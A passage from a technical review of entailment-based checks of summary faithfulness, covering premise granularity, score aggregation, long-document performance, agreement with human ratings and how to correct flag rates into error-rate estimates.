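| Whole document | One sentence | 57.4% | 73.1% |
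| Paragraph | Whole summary | 59.8% | 69.8% |
| Paragraph | One sentence | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Two sentences | Whole summary | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Two sentences | One sentence | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| One sentence | Whole summary | 58.7% | 68.4% |
| One sentence | One sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |

With the MultiNLI model, splitting both texts into sentences raises accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. (The paper doesn't explain why the 56.4% for whole documents is lower than the 61.3% in its main results.) With the VitaminC model, accuracy is 72.1% with or without splitting. That model is most accurate when the premise is the whole document and the hypothesis is one summary sentence.

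The model trained on VitaminC probably does better than the MultiNLI model because VitaminC's paired examples differ in one detail that changes the label. A model has to find that detail in the premise instead of judging whether the texts are broadly similar, and the same skill should help in a long article where most sentences are irrelevant. Length alone can't explain the MultiNLI model's failure, because the documents are the same in both columns. The other model also didn't learn to read long texts from VitaminC, whose premises average only 43 tokens.

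Glover and colleagues found the same pattern with three NLI models, using a single summary sentence as each hypothesis. In their middle option, they select the document sentences with the highest entailment scores, join them into one premise and run the model again.

| Premise | MultiNLI | ANLI | MultiNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document, up to 500 tokens | 58.8% | 60.6% | 76.4% |
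| Best few sentences, joined | 69.6% | 73.2% | 76.1% |
| Best single sentence | 74.3% | 72.7% | 75.1% |

ANLI has the longest premises of the common training sets, yet the model trained on it did almost as badly on whole documents as the model trained on MultiNLI. Training on moderately longer premises is apparently not enough to make a model reliable on whole documents.

VitaminC's training data may not deserve the credit, because the models also differ in architecture. The MultiNLI and ANLI models are both versions of RoBERTa, while the VitaminC model is an ALBERT. Training the same architecture on each dataset and testing it on whole documents would separate the effects of data and architecture, but neither paper reports this. It still makes sense for evaluators to test an NLI model on whole documents before assuming that the documents need to be split.

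The best granularity also depends on how the evaluator measures success. On FRANK, one of the six collections, Glover and colleagues' VitaminC model had slightly higher balanced accuracy with the whole document as premise than with single sentences (82.0% compared with 81.3%). But its scores correlated less strongly with FRANK's original graded ratings when the premise was the whole document (a Spearman correlation of 0.29 compared with 0.36).

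### Why the premise should not be shorter than the hypothesis

In the granularity table, a whole summary always works worse as a hypothesis than a single summary sentence, and the gap grows as the premise gets shorter. For the MultiNLI model, the gap is 1.0 percentage point when the premise is a whole document, 5.4 points when it is a paragraph, 7.2 when it is two sentences and 11.6 when it is one sentence. For the VitaminC model, the gap grows from 1.0 to 3.7 points.

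A document sentence entails a summary only if it supports every fact in the summary, and one sentence can rarely do that for a three-sentence summary. Even a faithful summary should therefore get a low score against every document sentence. Splitting both the document and the summary into sentences makes it more likely that each summary sentence will be entailed by a document sentence.

Laban and colleagues recommend that document pieces be at least as large as summary pieces. Even that isn't always enough, since one summary sentence can contain facts from several document sentences.

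### Averaging hides errors, and the minimum adds false alarms

On the SummaC benchmark, the zero-shot version did better when it averaged a summary's sentence scores than when it used only the lowest, even though a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Balanced accuracy was 72.1% with the average and 68.8% with the lowest score. Using only the highest score, which ignores errors in every other sentence, gave 69.1%.

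The minimum does badly because NLI scores are noisy. If a model wrongly gives a low score to 5% of supported sentences, the chance of at least one such mistake rises with each added sentence. Averaging reduces the effect of these mistakes but also hides real errors, especially in long summaries. The table shows both effects, assuming mistakes are independent. In the middle column, one sentence scores 0.04 and the others score 0.98.

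| Sentences in the summary | Average with one unsupported sentence | Faithful summaries that the minimum wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 14% |
| 7 | 0.85 | 30% |
| 15 | 0.92 | 54% |

At 15 sentences, neither rule works well. The average is so high that it nearly hides the error, while the minimum rejects more than half of the good summaries.

Taking the minimum of the sentence scores becomes more useful when those scores are better. SENTLI selects the document sentences that most strongly entail or contradict a summary sentence, joins them into one premise and runs the NLI model again. Glover and colleagues report that on the SummaC benchmark this method reached 73.3% when it averaged the sentence scores and 73.5% when it took the minimum. The minimum did better on four of the six collections and worse on the other two.

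*TRUE* found the same trade-off in a review of 180 examples that at least one of its three best measures had misclassified. Of these, 21 involved subtle inconsistencies. In one, a French presidential candidate and his wife answer police questions about claims that she was paid for fake work. The generated version changes this to claims that she worked illegally, but most of its other details are right. *TRUE* suggests that taking the minimum could catch such errors but cause more mistakes on good texts.

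Another option is to give more influence to sentences that are more likely to contain errors. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, studied 3,138 sentences from summaries of scientific papers and government reports. They parsed each summary into a tree of clauses linked by relations such as contrast or condition, and found that sentences with more complex structures were more likely to contain errors. Their method therefore raises a sentence's score to a higher power the more levels its structure has. A score of 0.9 becomes about 0.73 when cubed, so a complex sentence needs stronger support to keep a high score. This weighting only slightly improved MiniCheck, a model trained to check short statements, raising its average AUC on five summarisation tasks from 68.0 to 68.3.

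### Support that lies in several places

*Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* estimated that between 18% and 48% of summary sentences, depending on the dataset, drew on more than one document sentence. The estimate is approximate because it is based on shared words. In at least half of these cases, the document sentences didn't fit within a window of five sentences. In government reports and chemistry papers, they were usually 15 or more sentences apart, so splitting a document into paragraphs would also separate them.

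One summary sentence in the paper states that Lufthansa has launched a fresh legal challenge against a pilots' strike, which could cancel more than 1,000 flights. The article's first sentence reports the legal challenge and its second reports the strike, but neither supports the whole summary sentence, and nothing in the article supports the number of flights. All the sentence-level scores are therefore low and don't separate the supported part from the invented part. When the paper split the summary sentence in two, the article's first sentence gave much stronger support to the part about the legal challenge.

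The paper's method, InFusE, varies the size of the premise. It adds document sentences one at a time, starting with the most relevant, and stops when the next one would raise the probability of the neutral label. A sentence copied from the source may need only one document sentence as its premise, while a broad statement can have several.

On summaries of scientific papers, this raised the AUC to 71.4, compared with 69.4 for SummaC zero-shot and 62.8 for a check against the whole document. On chemistry papers, the best version reached only 59.3, not far above guessing. The whole-document check scored most supported sentences close to zero. The paper attributes this to irrelevant text in the premise, but averaging probably contributed too. The check cut long documents into chunks and averaged the scores, so a sentence fully supported by one chunk could still get a low score.

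Glover and colleagues' results also fit this account. On XSumFaith, where one sentence summarises an entire article, their VitaminC model scored 69.8% with the whole document as the premise and 65.6% with single sentences. On FactCC, single sentences did better, scoring 89.9% against 84.6%. FactCC's summaries, which come from systems trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, tend to copy more of the source, so one article sentence is more often enough as the premise.

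### Pronouns and badly cut sentences

Splitting also removes the context that shows what a word refers to. If an article says "Maria Ortiz trained in Madrid. She opened the clinic in 2019", the second sentence alone doesn't entail that Ortiz opened the clinic. A strict model will reject that claim in a summary even though it is true, while a lenient one may accept it with any woman's name. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* found that all the methods it examined gave relatively high scores to sentences with wrong pronouns or references, although it had few examples.

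Software can also miss the boundaries between sentences. Many documents in FRANK have no space after a full stop, and Glover and colleagues noticed that NLTK, which Laban and colleagues had used to split text into sentences, then treats several sentences as one. For example, it treated four sentences about Anzac Day as one. NLTK found an average of 16.0 sentences per FRANK document, while another program, spaCy, found 20.9.

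The faulty splitting gave the study's highest Pearson correlation with FRANK's ratings, 0.39 compared with 0.35 for the correct version. The fault had made some premises longer, so this result isn't evidence for single-sentence premises.

### Splitting sentences into claims

If a summary sentence contains several facts, an evaluator can split it further. Glover and colleagues tried this with software that identifies who did what to whom in each sentence, but it didn't help. With the VitaminC model and single document sentences as premises, balanced accuracy fell from 75.1% to 71.4%. In tests of InFusE, splitting summary sentences helped on scientific papers but hurt on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, where many sentences were already short.

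*FENICE* (Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli, 2024) got better results by combining smaller hypotheses with larger premises. A language model first rewrites the summary as a list of claims, each stating one fact. An NLI model then scores each claim against every document sentence using e − c and keeps the best match.

*FENICE* next uses a separate model to find words in the document that refer to the same thing, swaps them in the best-matching sentence and scores that sentence again. In one example, the claim is "The aircraft went down overnight Monday", and the best-matching sentence begins "A small plane went down overnight Monday". Before the swap, the NLI model gave this pair only 0.6 because it did not treat the plane and the aircraft as the same thing.

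If the score is still below 0.8, the method tries every run of five consecutive sentences, and also the whole document, and keeps the highest result. The summary's score is the average over its claims. Scirè and colleagues added these parts one after another and measured the effect on news summaries from relatively recent systems:

| Version | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Summary sentences compared with document sentences | 55.9% |
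| Claims instead of summary sentences | 58.8% |
| References replaced | 61.5% |
| Longer passages and the whole document added | 70.6% |

The longer premises brought the largest gain, 9.1 points, compared with 2.9 for claims and 2.7 for references. Splitting the hypothesis into claims therefore works best when the premise can still be long. But when the method takes the highest score over many passages, a claim that contains several facts and has been taken out of its context has more chances to pass by accident. The ablation doesn't measure this risk separately.

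Checking each claim separately also lets a reader see which claim failed and which passage supports each of the others, which a single score for the whole text does not show.

### How accuracy changes with length

To test the effect of length, *TRUE* pooled all its datasets except VitaminC, divided the examples into six groups by source length, and ran its three best measures on 1,000 examples from each group. The measures were SummaC zero-shot, which splits the text, *TRUE*'s own 11-billion-parameter ANLI model, which read the whole source, and a method that generated and answered questions. All three became less accurate on sources longer than 200 tokens, even though splitting is supposed to make SummaC less sensitive to length.

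The decline was moderate, however. On sources of more than 500 tokens, the NLI model and the question-based measure still had AUCs above 0.825. In Glover and colleagues' study, by contrast, the smaller ANLI model performed close to chance on whole documents. Model size may explain part of the difference, but the two studies also used different measures and data.

We also can't attribute the whole decline to length. The short sources in *TRUE* come mostly from fact-checking, dialogue and paraphrase datasets, while the long ones are news articles with summaries, so the groups also differ in task, in the kinds of errors and in how people labelled them. Adding irrelevant sentences to the same sources would isolate the effect of length.

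### Tests on papers, stories and book chapters

People now ask language models to summarise documents much longer than news articles. Scirè and colleagues had an expert judge 338 summaries of 26 stories that averaged 664 sentences each. *FENICE* reached a balanced accuracy of 66.2%, compared with 61.7% for Chen and Eger's NLI measure and 61.3% for AlignScore, a model trained on NLI and several related tasks. All three did better than guessing, but they would misjudge more than a third of the summaries if faithful and unfaithful ones were equally common.

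Zhong and Litman tested several checkers on five kinds of longer summary, whose sources averaged between 669 words (sets of news articles) and 4,612 words (chemistry papers). MiniCheck's average AUC was 55.8 when it checked each summary whole, and 68.0 when it checked each summary sentence separately and averaged the results. Prompting GPT-4o, a large language model from 2024, to check the summaries gave a slightly lower 67.5. Splitting the summary therefore still helps with long documents, even with a purpose-built checker.

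Zhong and Litman also used the document's structure to decide where to split the source. AlignScore and similar tools split it into chunks of a fixed size, which can separate a statement from the sentence that explains it. With MiniCheck, splitting by structure raised the AUC from 78.7 to 85.2 on scientific papers and from 83.2 to 87.5 on government reports. On sets of news articles, where one input joins several separate texts, the AUC fell from 57.7 to 44.8. The average over all five tasks hardly changed. Structure seems to help when a document has a single, clear organisation.

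*Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) built a harder test from book chapters averaging 5,101 tokens and expert summaries averaging 505. GPT-4o corrupted about half of the summaries, either by adding an invented sentence or by rewriting one sentence to contradict the original. A checker therefore had to find one bad sentence in a long summary and compare it with a much longer source.

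AlignScore could hardly distinguish the corrupted summaries from the others. Neither could Longformer or another long-text model, although Liu and colleagues had trained both on examples from the same dataset. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, reached a balanced accuracy of 57.4%. A method that used GPT-4o-mini to extract claims and check them one by one reached only 54.0%, so claim extraction isn't a reliable remedy either.

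Liu and colleagues' own model encodes the source and summary in chunks and learns which chunks to compare. They report a balanced accuracy of 67.2%, which conflicts with their reported precision of 54.5% and recall of 73.2%. Given the dataset's proportion of corrupted summaries, those figures imply a balanced accuracy of about 54%, or 58% if faithful summaries count as the positive class. They also trained the model on the same kind of artificial errors they tested it on. The evidence that the other checkers fail is therefore stronger than the evidence that this one works, although no human verified the labels.

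### Scores that change when the meaning doesn't

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested the stability of six measures on science fiction stories, legal judgments and sets of computer science papers. GPT-4o rewrote summaries in seven ways that should leave them equally faithful, such as replacing words with synonyms, compressing the text or replacing a word with its negated opposite ("not closed" for "open"). A good measure should give the original and the rewrite about the same score.

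None of the six did so consistently. Both versions of SummaC were moderately stable, but compressed and negated summaries affected them, especially for stories and legal judgments. Compression probably puts more facts in each summary sentence, so a single document sentence is less likely to support the whole sentence.

For each summary sentence, Mujahid and colleagues retrieved similar sentences from the source, along with up to two neighbours on each side. On legal judgments, adding the neighbours raised AlignScore's average from 0.36 to 0.64, but SummaC zero-shot's only from 0.36 to 0.39. They conclude that NLI-based measures don't respond to wider context. A simpler explanation is that SummaC normally cuts the premise back into single sentences, so it can't combine a sentence with its neighbours. The result may be weak evidence about NLI models that read the whole passage at once.

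They also examined sentences that resemble many parts of the source, which tend to be general statements with support scattered across it. Most measures gave these sentences lower scores when the source was a story or legal judgment, but many gave them higher scores when it was a set of papers, perhaps because several papers repeat the same point.

These tests have no human labels, so a lower score for a general statement could mean that the measure missed the evidence or that the statement was wrong. Some of the rise in AlignScore's scores could also come from unsupported sentences that now pass. The rewriting test is more informative because, if GPT-4o preserved the meaning, the score shouldn't change much whichever label is correct.

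### Models that can read more

The 512-token limit is the easiest of these problems to remove. ModernBERT, a newer encoder, accepts up to 8,192 tokens, enough for the average chapter in Liu and colleagues' test. *LettuceDetect* (2025) uses ModernBERT to detect hallucinations in answers based on retrieved documents. *ORION Grounded in Context* (2025) splits an output into statements and retrieves evidence for each. Older encoders accept only short inputs, so ORION could retrieve only a few chunks of the source per statement and was more likely to miss the right ones. ModernBERT might ease this problem, but the paper reports no test of this.

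Developers can also retrain models on long premises, which addresses both the input length limit and the mismatch with the sentence pairs used in training. But a model that can read a whole chapter still has to find the relevant sentences, combine them correctly and notice one false statement among many true ones. SummaC's four-sentence document was short enough for any of these models, yet the whole-document check still gave its faulty summary a score of 0.91.

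## How well do entailment scores agree with human ratings?

Entailment scores usually agree with human ratings of faithfulness better than word overlap does, but the agreement varies widely. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) tested two general NLI models on the same short hotel descriptions and found Spearman correlations with human ratings of 0.67 and 0.08. Agreement varies not only with the choice of NLI model but also because human ratings contain mistakes and because a score that ranks systems well can be unreliable for judging a single output.

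### 2,500 summaries of BBC articles

Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles and five one-sentence summaries of each, four from different systems and one by the journalist. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs and marked any words the article didn't support. In a second task, three annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google to check whether the system summaries with marked words were true anyway.

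The entailment score comes from BERT-Large, an early language model, trained on MultiNLI. The table gives the Spearman correlation of this score, and of some alternatives, with the human ratings.

| Measure | Faithfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |

Entailment clearly did best, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to ROUGE-1 and BERTScore. Both measured how similar the system's summary was to the journalist's, which is weak evidence of faithfulness to the article because the annotators found unsupported content in 76.9% of the journalists' summaries.

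The question-answering measure generated questions from the summary and checked whether the article gave the same answers. Some questions were too easy to reveal an error. One summary gave "the loss of a coal mine" as the cause of a coal mine's collapse, but the only question was what type of mine had collapsed.

The systems in this study are long obsolete, and more than 70% of their summaries contained hallucinations. One summary described Sadiq Khan as a former mayor of London before he had held the office. Entailment scores correlated moderately with human ratings of these summaries, but they may do worse on the subtler mistakes of current models.

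### Why the correlation with factuality is lower

The entailment model receives only the article, so it has no evidence about whether an unsupported statement is true. For example, one article describes how Zac Goldsmith became the Conservative candidate for mayor of London but doesn't mention the year of the election. The journalist's summary correctly gives the year as 2016, so the summary should get a low entailment score but a high factuality rating.

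Maynez and colleagues left the journalists' summaries out of the factuality task because they were presumably true. Depending on the system, only 2.6% to 7.8% of the generated summaries were unfaithful but factual, meaning that they added true information that was not in the source.

These summaries explain only part of the gap between the two correlations. If every faithful summary also counts as factual, the two labels differ for only about 5% of the systems' summaries. Assuming the score can't separate true hallucinations from false ones, that difference would lower a correlation of 0.431 to about 0.38, but the reported figure is 0.264. The published shares count an unfaithful summary as factual only if all three annotators agreed, so a graded rating might differ more from faithfulness. Maynez and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the ratings for the correlations.

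The distinction still matters when evaluators compare language models with human writers. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that human summaries scored below the average of five language models on only one dataset, SciNews, and only when they were checked against the source alone, without outside knowledge. The paper attributes this to people more often adding outside facts deliberately to give context, while models more often invent them. A forward entailment score should penalise both kinds of addition.

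### Choosing among four summaries

Maynez and colleagues also used the entailment score to choose the best of the four system summaries for each article. The table compares this with always using the best single system. For the last row, they first trained the NLI model further on their own faithfulness annotations, then tested it on examples it hadn't seen.

| Method | Faithful | Faithful or factual | ROUGE-1 |
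|---|---|---|---|
| Best single system | 26.9% | 34.7% | 38.42 |
| Highest entailment score | 31.5% | 38.6% | 35.93 |
| Highest score after further training | 31.7% | 38.8% | 37.31 |

Choosing summaries by entailment raised the share that were faithful by 4.6 percentage points, but the chosen summaries shared fewer words with the journalists' summaries. The overlap fell partly because the other three systems had much lower ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap, than the best one. Further training recovered about half of the loss in ROUGE-1 but hardly changed the share of faithful summaries.

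More than two-thirds of the chosen summaries still contained hallucinations. For many articles, probably none of the four candidates was faithful, so any selection method would have failed.

### Results on 11 datasets

*TRUE* tested whether measures could separate supported outputs from unsupported ones across several tasks. It labeled each output in 11 datasets by whether the source supported all of it. Three measures did much better than the rest: an 11-billion-parameter NLI model, SummaC zero-shot, and Q², which generates questions from the output, answers them from the source and compares the answers with an NLI model.

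The table gives each measure's AUC, multiplied by 100. The combined score is the average of the three. The averages in the last row exclude FEVER and VitaminC because SummaC's NLI model had trained on data from both.

| Dataset | Task | NLI model | SummaC | Q² | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | Summaries | 89.4 | 89.1 | 87.8 | 91.2 |
| SummEval | Summaries | 80.5 | 81.7 | 78.8 | 82.9 |
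| MNBM | Summaries | 77.9 | 71.3 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
| QAGS-CNNDM | Summaries | 82.1 | 80.9 | 83.5 | 87.7 |
| QAGS-XSum | Summaries | 83.8 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 84.8 |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.7 | 86.2 |
| Q² data | Dialogue | 72.7 | 77.4 | 80.9 | 82.8 |
| DialFact | Dialogue | 77.7 | 84.1 | 86.1 | 90.4 |
| PAWS | Paraphrase | 86.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 | 91.2 |
| FEVER | Fact-checking | 93.2 | Excluded | 88.4 | 94.7 |
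| VitaminC | Fact-checking | 88.3 | Excluded | 81.4 | 96.1 |
| Average of nine | | 81.5 | 81.4 | 80.7 | 86.0 |

The next best measure, BARTScore, averaged 72.2, and word overlap averaged 63.8. The three leading measures have similar averages but quite different results on individual datasets. The NLI model did best on MNBM, which contains Maynez and colleagues' BBC summaries, while Q² did best on the dialogue data that its own developers labelled.

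Simpler measures can outperform NLI models. On BEGIN, word overlap scored 86.4 and BERTScore 87.9, compared with 82.6 for the NLI model. Supported replies in that dataset share far more words with the source than unsupported ones do, so counting shared words is enough to tell most of them apart.

Combining the three measures helps because they often make different mistakes. *TRUE* found 25,761 cases in which at least one of the three was wrong but their average was right. In 85.2% of these, only one measure had failed. On MNBM, however, the combination did slightly worse than the NLI model alone.

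Agreement with human ratings also depends on the NLI model's size. A smaller version averaged 76.8, 4.7 points below the larger version's 81.5. Many off-the-shelf NLI models are smaller still, so they are unlikely to average 81.5.

### Mistakes in the human ratings

Some apparent errors by the measures are really errors in the labels. *TRUE* re-examined three groups of examples and found wrong labels in 35 of 80 that all three leading measures had misclassified, 27 of 100 that one or two of them had misclassified, and 10 of 100 chosen at random. The reviewers presumably knew that the measures had disagreed with the labels in the first two groups, which could have influenced them.

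An error rate of even 10% in the human labels distorts the results. If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong at random, a perfect checker will have an AUC of about 0.90. A less accurate checker can also score higher than a more accurate one if it repeats the annotators' mistakes.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) audited 1,749 examples from fact-checking benchmarks and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous, for instance because the verdict depended on how strictly one treats rounding. Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the models' ranking.

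Trained annotators can agree fairly well with each other. In the BBC study, kappa across the sets of summaries ranged from 0.67 to 0.73 for whether a word was faithful or hallucinated, and from 0.88 to 0.91 for whether a summary was true.

Researchers have to combine several annotators' judgments into one label, and the rule they choose can change the results a lot. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked the same word, so about 23% of the 2,500 summaries counted as faithful. *TRUE* took a majority vote on whether each summary contained any hallucination, and 10% of the same summaries counted as faithful.

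Crowdworkers may be much less reliable. Schmidtová and colleagues paid 124 people to mark errors in hotel descriptions written by a language model, and only 24% passed both attention checks. One check described a hotel in Dubai as having views across the Hudson River. Experts reviewed a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly more than half. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked information as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in a long source.

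Raters may also overlook a single error in a summary that is mostly right. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested this by having five language models label each sentence of a summary as faithful or unfaithful. They compared the minimum and the average of these labels with the human label for the whole summary. If raters judged a summary unfaithful whenever it contained one unfaithful sentence, the minimum should predict their labels better than the average, provided the sentence labels are accurate enough.

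The average did better for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on two others. Zhang and colleagues also looked at summaries that humans had labeled faithful but that contained sentences all five models had flagged. A reviewer checked 78 of those sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful.

The evidence is weaker for some benchmarks than others. HaluEval, one of the two with the clearest results, appears to use newspapers' reference summaries as its faithful examples, so it may not be a good test of agreement with raters' judgments. But the finding offers another reason why averaging sentence scores worked better than taking the minimum on the SummaC benchmark, which is that some of the human labels may have been lenient, in addition to the sentence scores being noisy.

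### Ranking systems, ranking outputs and judging one output

A developer choosing between two systems needs only their average scores, and random mistakes largely cancel out in an average. Suppose 10% of system A's outputs and 20% of system B's are unsupported, and a checker is right on 80% of supported outputs and 80% of unsupported ones. It will flag about 26% of A's outputs and 32% of B's, so it ranks A first correctly even though fewer than a third of its flags on A's outputs are correct. With 1,000 outputs from each system, a six-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

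The ranking can be wrong if the checker's error rates differ between the two systems. If B copies more from the source, the checker might wrongly flag only 10% of its supported outputs. It would then flag 24% of B's outputs overall and rank B first, even though it is the worse system. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, found this kind of bias in five newer checkers, which tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased the source heavily and to accept unsupported claims that shared many words with it.

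In Maynez and colleagues' results, entailment scores agreed with human ratings more closely for whole systems than for individual summaries. If we rank their four systems by the share of summaries that the NLI model labelled as entailed, the ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking by human-rated faithfulness. For individual summaries, the correlation between the entailment score and the faithfulness rating was only 0.431. Four systems are too few for a precise estimate, but Chen and Eger found the same pattern when they compared averages per system with scores for single summaries.

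Agreement with human ratings can be much higher for systems than for individual summaries. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, propose a measure based on matching names, relations and quantities. On SummEval, it had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings of 16 systems but only 0.084 with ratings of 1,600 individual summaries. The 0.66 figure uses the average of four quality ratings, so it isn't mainly a measure of faithfulness. For consistency with the source alone, the correlation across systems was 0.25.

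Ranking individual outputs is harder because each mistake counts, and the usual correlations also depend on how many outputs are supported. For yes-or-no labels and scores without ties, Spearman correlation and AUC are related by

ρ ≈ (2 × AUC − 1) × √(3p(1 − p))

where p is the share of supported outputs. A checker with an AUC of 0.80 has a correlation of about 0.52 if half the outputs are supported, but only about 0.23 if 95% are. The checker is equally good at separating the two classes in both cases, so we can't compare correlations from different datasets without knowing p.

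On SummEval, Katwe and colleagues report a correlation with human ratings of only 0.134 for an NLI measure modelled on SummaC, about the same as ROUGE-L's 0.139. They attribute this to 81.6% of the summaries having received the highest possible consistency rating. But with that share of top ratings, a perfect checker could still reach a correlation of about 0.67, and the AUC of 81.7 that *TRUE* measured for SummaC corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43.

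A more likely explanation is that the two studies computed different scores. Katwe and colleagues averaged 1 − c over the summary's sentences, so a neutral sentence scores close to 1, whereas the original SummaC gives higher scores for entailment.

An evaluator also needs a threshold to classify a single output, and a score that ranks outputs well can still classify them badly. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) found that an NLI-based version of Q² did worse than chance at classifying outputs on BEGIN, although it ranked near the top on a measure that needs no threshold.

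### Studies of newer models' output

In the hotel study, a large language model wrote descriptions from longer texts about each hotel. Schmidtová and colleagues compared automatic scores for 120 of these descriptions with the percentage of raters who found an error in each. Each description had at least 19 ratings from people who had passed an attention check.

| Measure | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
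| Newer NLI model (ModernBERT) | 0.67 |
| Word overlap | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 |
| BLEU | 0.51 |
| Older NLI model (DeBERTa) | 0.08 |

The newer NLI model had been trained on more data. The older model gave almost every description a score close to 0 or 1. Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so this alone wouldn't lower it much. The older model must also have ordered the descriptions badly. With only 120 examples, the newer model's small lead over word overlap could easily be due to chance.

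These results are encouraging if you can test several NLI models on rated examples, but they give little reason to trust an untested model. Word overlap did well partly because these short descriptions reuse the source's wording.

Agreement was weaker for summaries of clinical trials. *Faithful by Design* used a small DeBERTa model to score summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash against the trial records. The scores had a correlation of 0.304 with human ratings, but this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.53) because a single annotator rated only 51 examples.

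Unsupported claims were the most serious problem in these summaries, but the entailment score had almost no correlation (−0.058) with human ratings of them. *Faithful by Design* suggests that a plausible claim can score well if it doesn't contradict the record. That would explain why a check for contradictions would miss such claims, but an entailment model should label them neutral and give them low scores.

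The small model and unusual premises may be better explanations. The premise was a set of database fields about the trial, unlike the prose that NLI models usually train on. Average entailment scores for the three systems were only 0.160 to 0.251, so many supported sentences probably scored low too. That would leave little difference between their scores and those of unsupported claims.

*Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025) also found that a DeBERTa model was stricter than human raters. For both of the self-correcting summarization systems it tested, people chose entailment more often than the model did and neutral less often. An evaluator who counts the model's neutral labels as failures would therefore report more unsupported summaries than people find.

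General NLI models may do better when they compare a short answer with a reference answer. *Revisiting NLI* (2025) found that an off-the-shelf NLI model combined with word matching agreed with human judgments more closely than the other automatic measures did, for answers from all five language models tested. The word matching may help with bare names and numbers, which can be hard to judge with an NLI model alone.

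### From flags to an error rate

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them unsupported, and a checker correctly classifies 80% of the supported outputs and 80% of the unsupported ones.

| | Unsupported | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Passed | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The checker catches 40 of the 50 unsupported outputs, but it also flags 190 supported ones, so only about 17% of its 230 flags are correct. The flags are still useful for choosing what to review. A person who reads only the flagged outputs will find 80% of the errors in 23% of the outputs. Of the outputs that pass, 1.3% are unsupported.

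The flag rate is a bad estimate of the error rate. The metric flags 23% of outputs as unsupported, but only 5% are. This can happen even with a balanced accuracy of 80%, because supported outputs, which can be wrongly flagged, outnumber unsupported ones 19 to 1.

If we know how often the checker is right on each class, we can correct the estimate. Let θ be the true share of unsupported outputs, s the share of unsupported outputs that the checker flags, and t the share of supported outputs that it passes. The expected flag rate r is

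r = sθ + (1 − t)(1 − θ)

The first term counts correct flags and the second counts false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (r + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Here, θ = (0.23 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.60 = 0.05, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that judge text. The same algebra applies to an NLI model with a threshold.

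We have to estimate s and t from examples that people have labelled, and small errors in those estimates can change the corrected error rate considerably. If we estimated t as 0.77 instead of 0.80, the corrected error rate would be 0%. If we estimated it as 0.85, the rate would be about 12%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. With 100 labelled examples of each class, the formula puts the error rate in our example between 0% and about 17%. Labelling 200 random outputs by hand and ignoring the checker would typically give a narrower interval, about 3% to 9%. If 5% of outputs are unsupported, finding 100 unsupported examples would also take about 2,000 labels.

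The correction works better with a more accurate checker. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when its divisor, s + t − 1, is small. This divisor equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so it is 0.60 for our checker but 0.20 for one with a balanced accuracy of 60%. Dividing by 0.20 makes any error in the numerator five times as large.

The same paper describes an alternative that starts with the error rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the checker's flag rates on the new outputs and on that sample. With a weak checker, the fraction can be close to zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

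Balanced accuracy alone isn't enough to correct a checker's estimate of a system's error rate, because two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can make opposite kinds of mistakes. Godbole and Jia tested two checkers with balanced accuracies of about 69% on summaries of media interviews. For a system with an actual error rate of 19.2%, one checker flagged 6.3% of claims and the other flagged 31.4%.

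The correction also assumes that s and t are the same for the labelled examples and the new outputs. Godbole and Jia tested this by estimating both rates on one system's outputs and using them to correct the error rates of five other systems. The correction reduced the average gap between the estimated and actual error rates from 14.4 to 7.2 percentage points for answers to search questions, but increased it from 3.9 to 15.3 points for news summaries.

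The results were worst when the rates used for correction were estimated on the most faithful system, which produced too few unsupported claims to measure reliably how often the checker caught them. On news summaries, the average error for the other systems rose from 4.5 points without correction to 65.6 points with it.

Godbole and Jia got better estimates by choosing a threshold at which the flag rate matched the human-labelled error rate. When they applied that threshold to the other systems, the average error in the estimates fell to 1.9 points for news summaries and 3.4 points for answers to search questions. Choosing the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy instead made the estimates worse than no adjustment.

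## Which errors escape, and what happens when outputs are selected by the score?

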